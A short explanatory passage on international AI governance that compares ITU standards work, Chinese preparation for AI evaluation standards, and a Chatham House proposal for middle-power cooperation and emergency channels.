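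Some people doubt that negotiations among all UN members are the right way to set AI rules. At the Geneva summit, the ITU's Bilel Jamoussi argued that technical standards are the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI. Because the ITU is a UN agency, working on standards there would avoid treaty talks but keep the work within the UN. It would also favour whoever sends the most engineers. Stokel-Walker found that Chinese institutions are well prepared for this work and that a state-backed academy is leading the effort on how to evaluate AI models.

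Chatham House's 2026 comment favours cooperation among middle powers, countries with international influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI. These countries would share information about threats, support cross-border response teams and set up emergency channels in places such as Switzerland or Singapore, alongside the UN Dialogue. For the hospital, such help could arrive within hours, while the Global Mechanism's plenary meets once a year. But the proposal would build on a network that includes only some countries, among them Britain, Japan and Kenya. A government outside that network might have little to rely on beyond the OEWG's contact directory.
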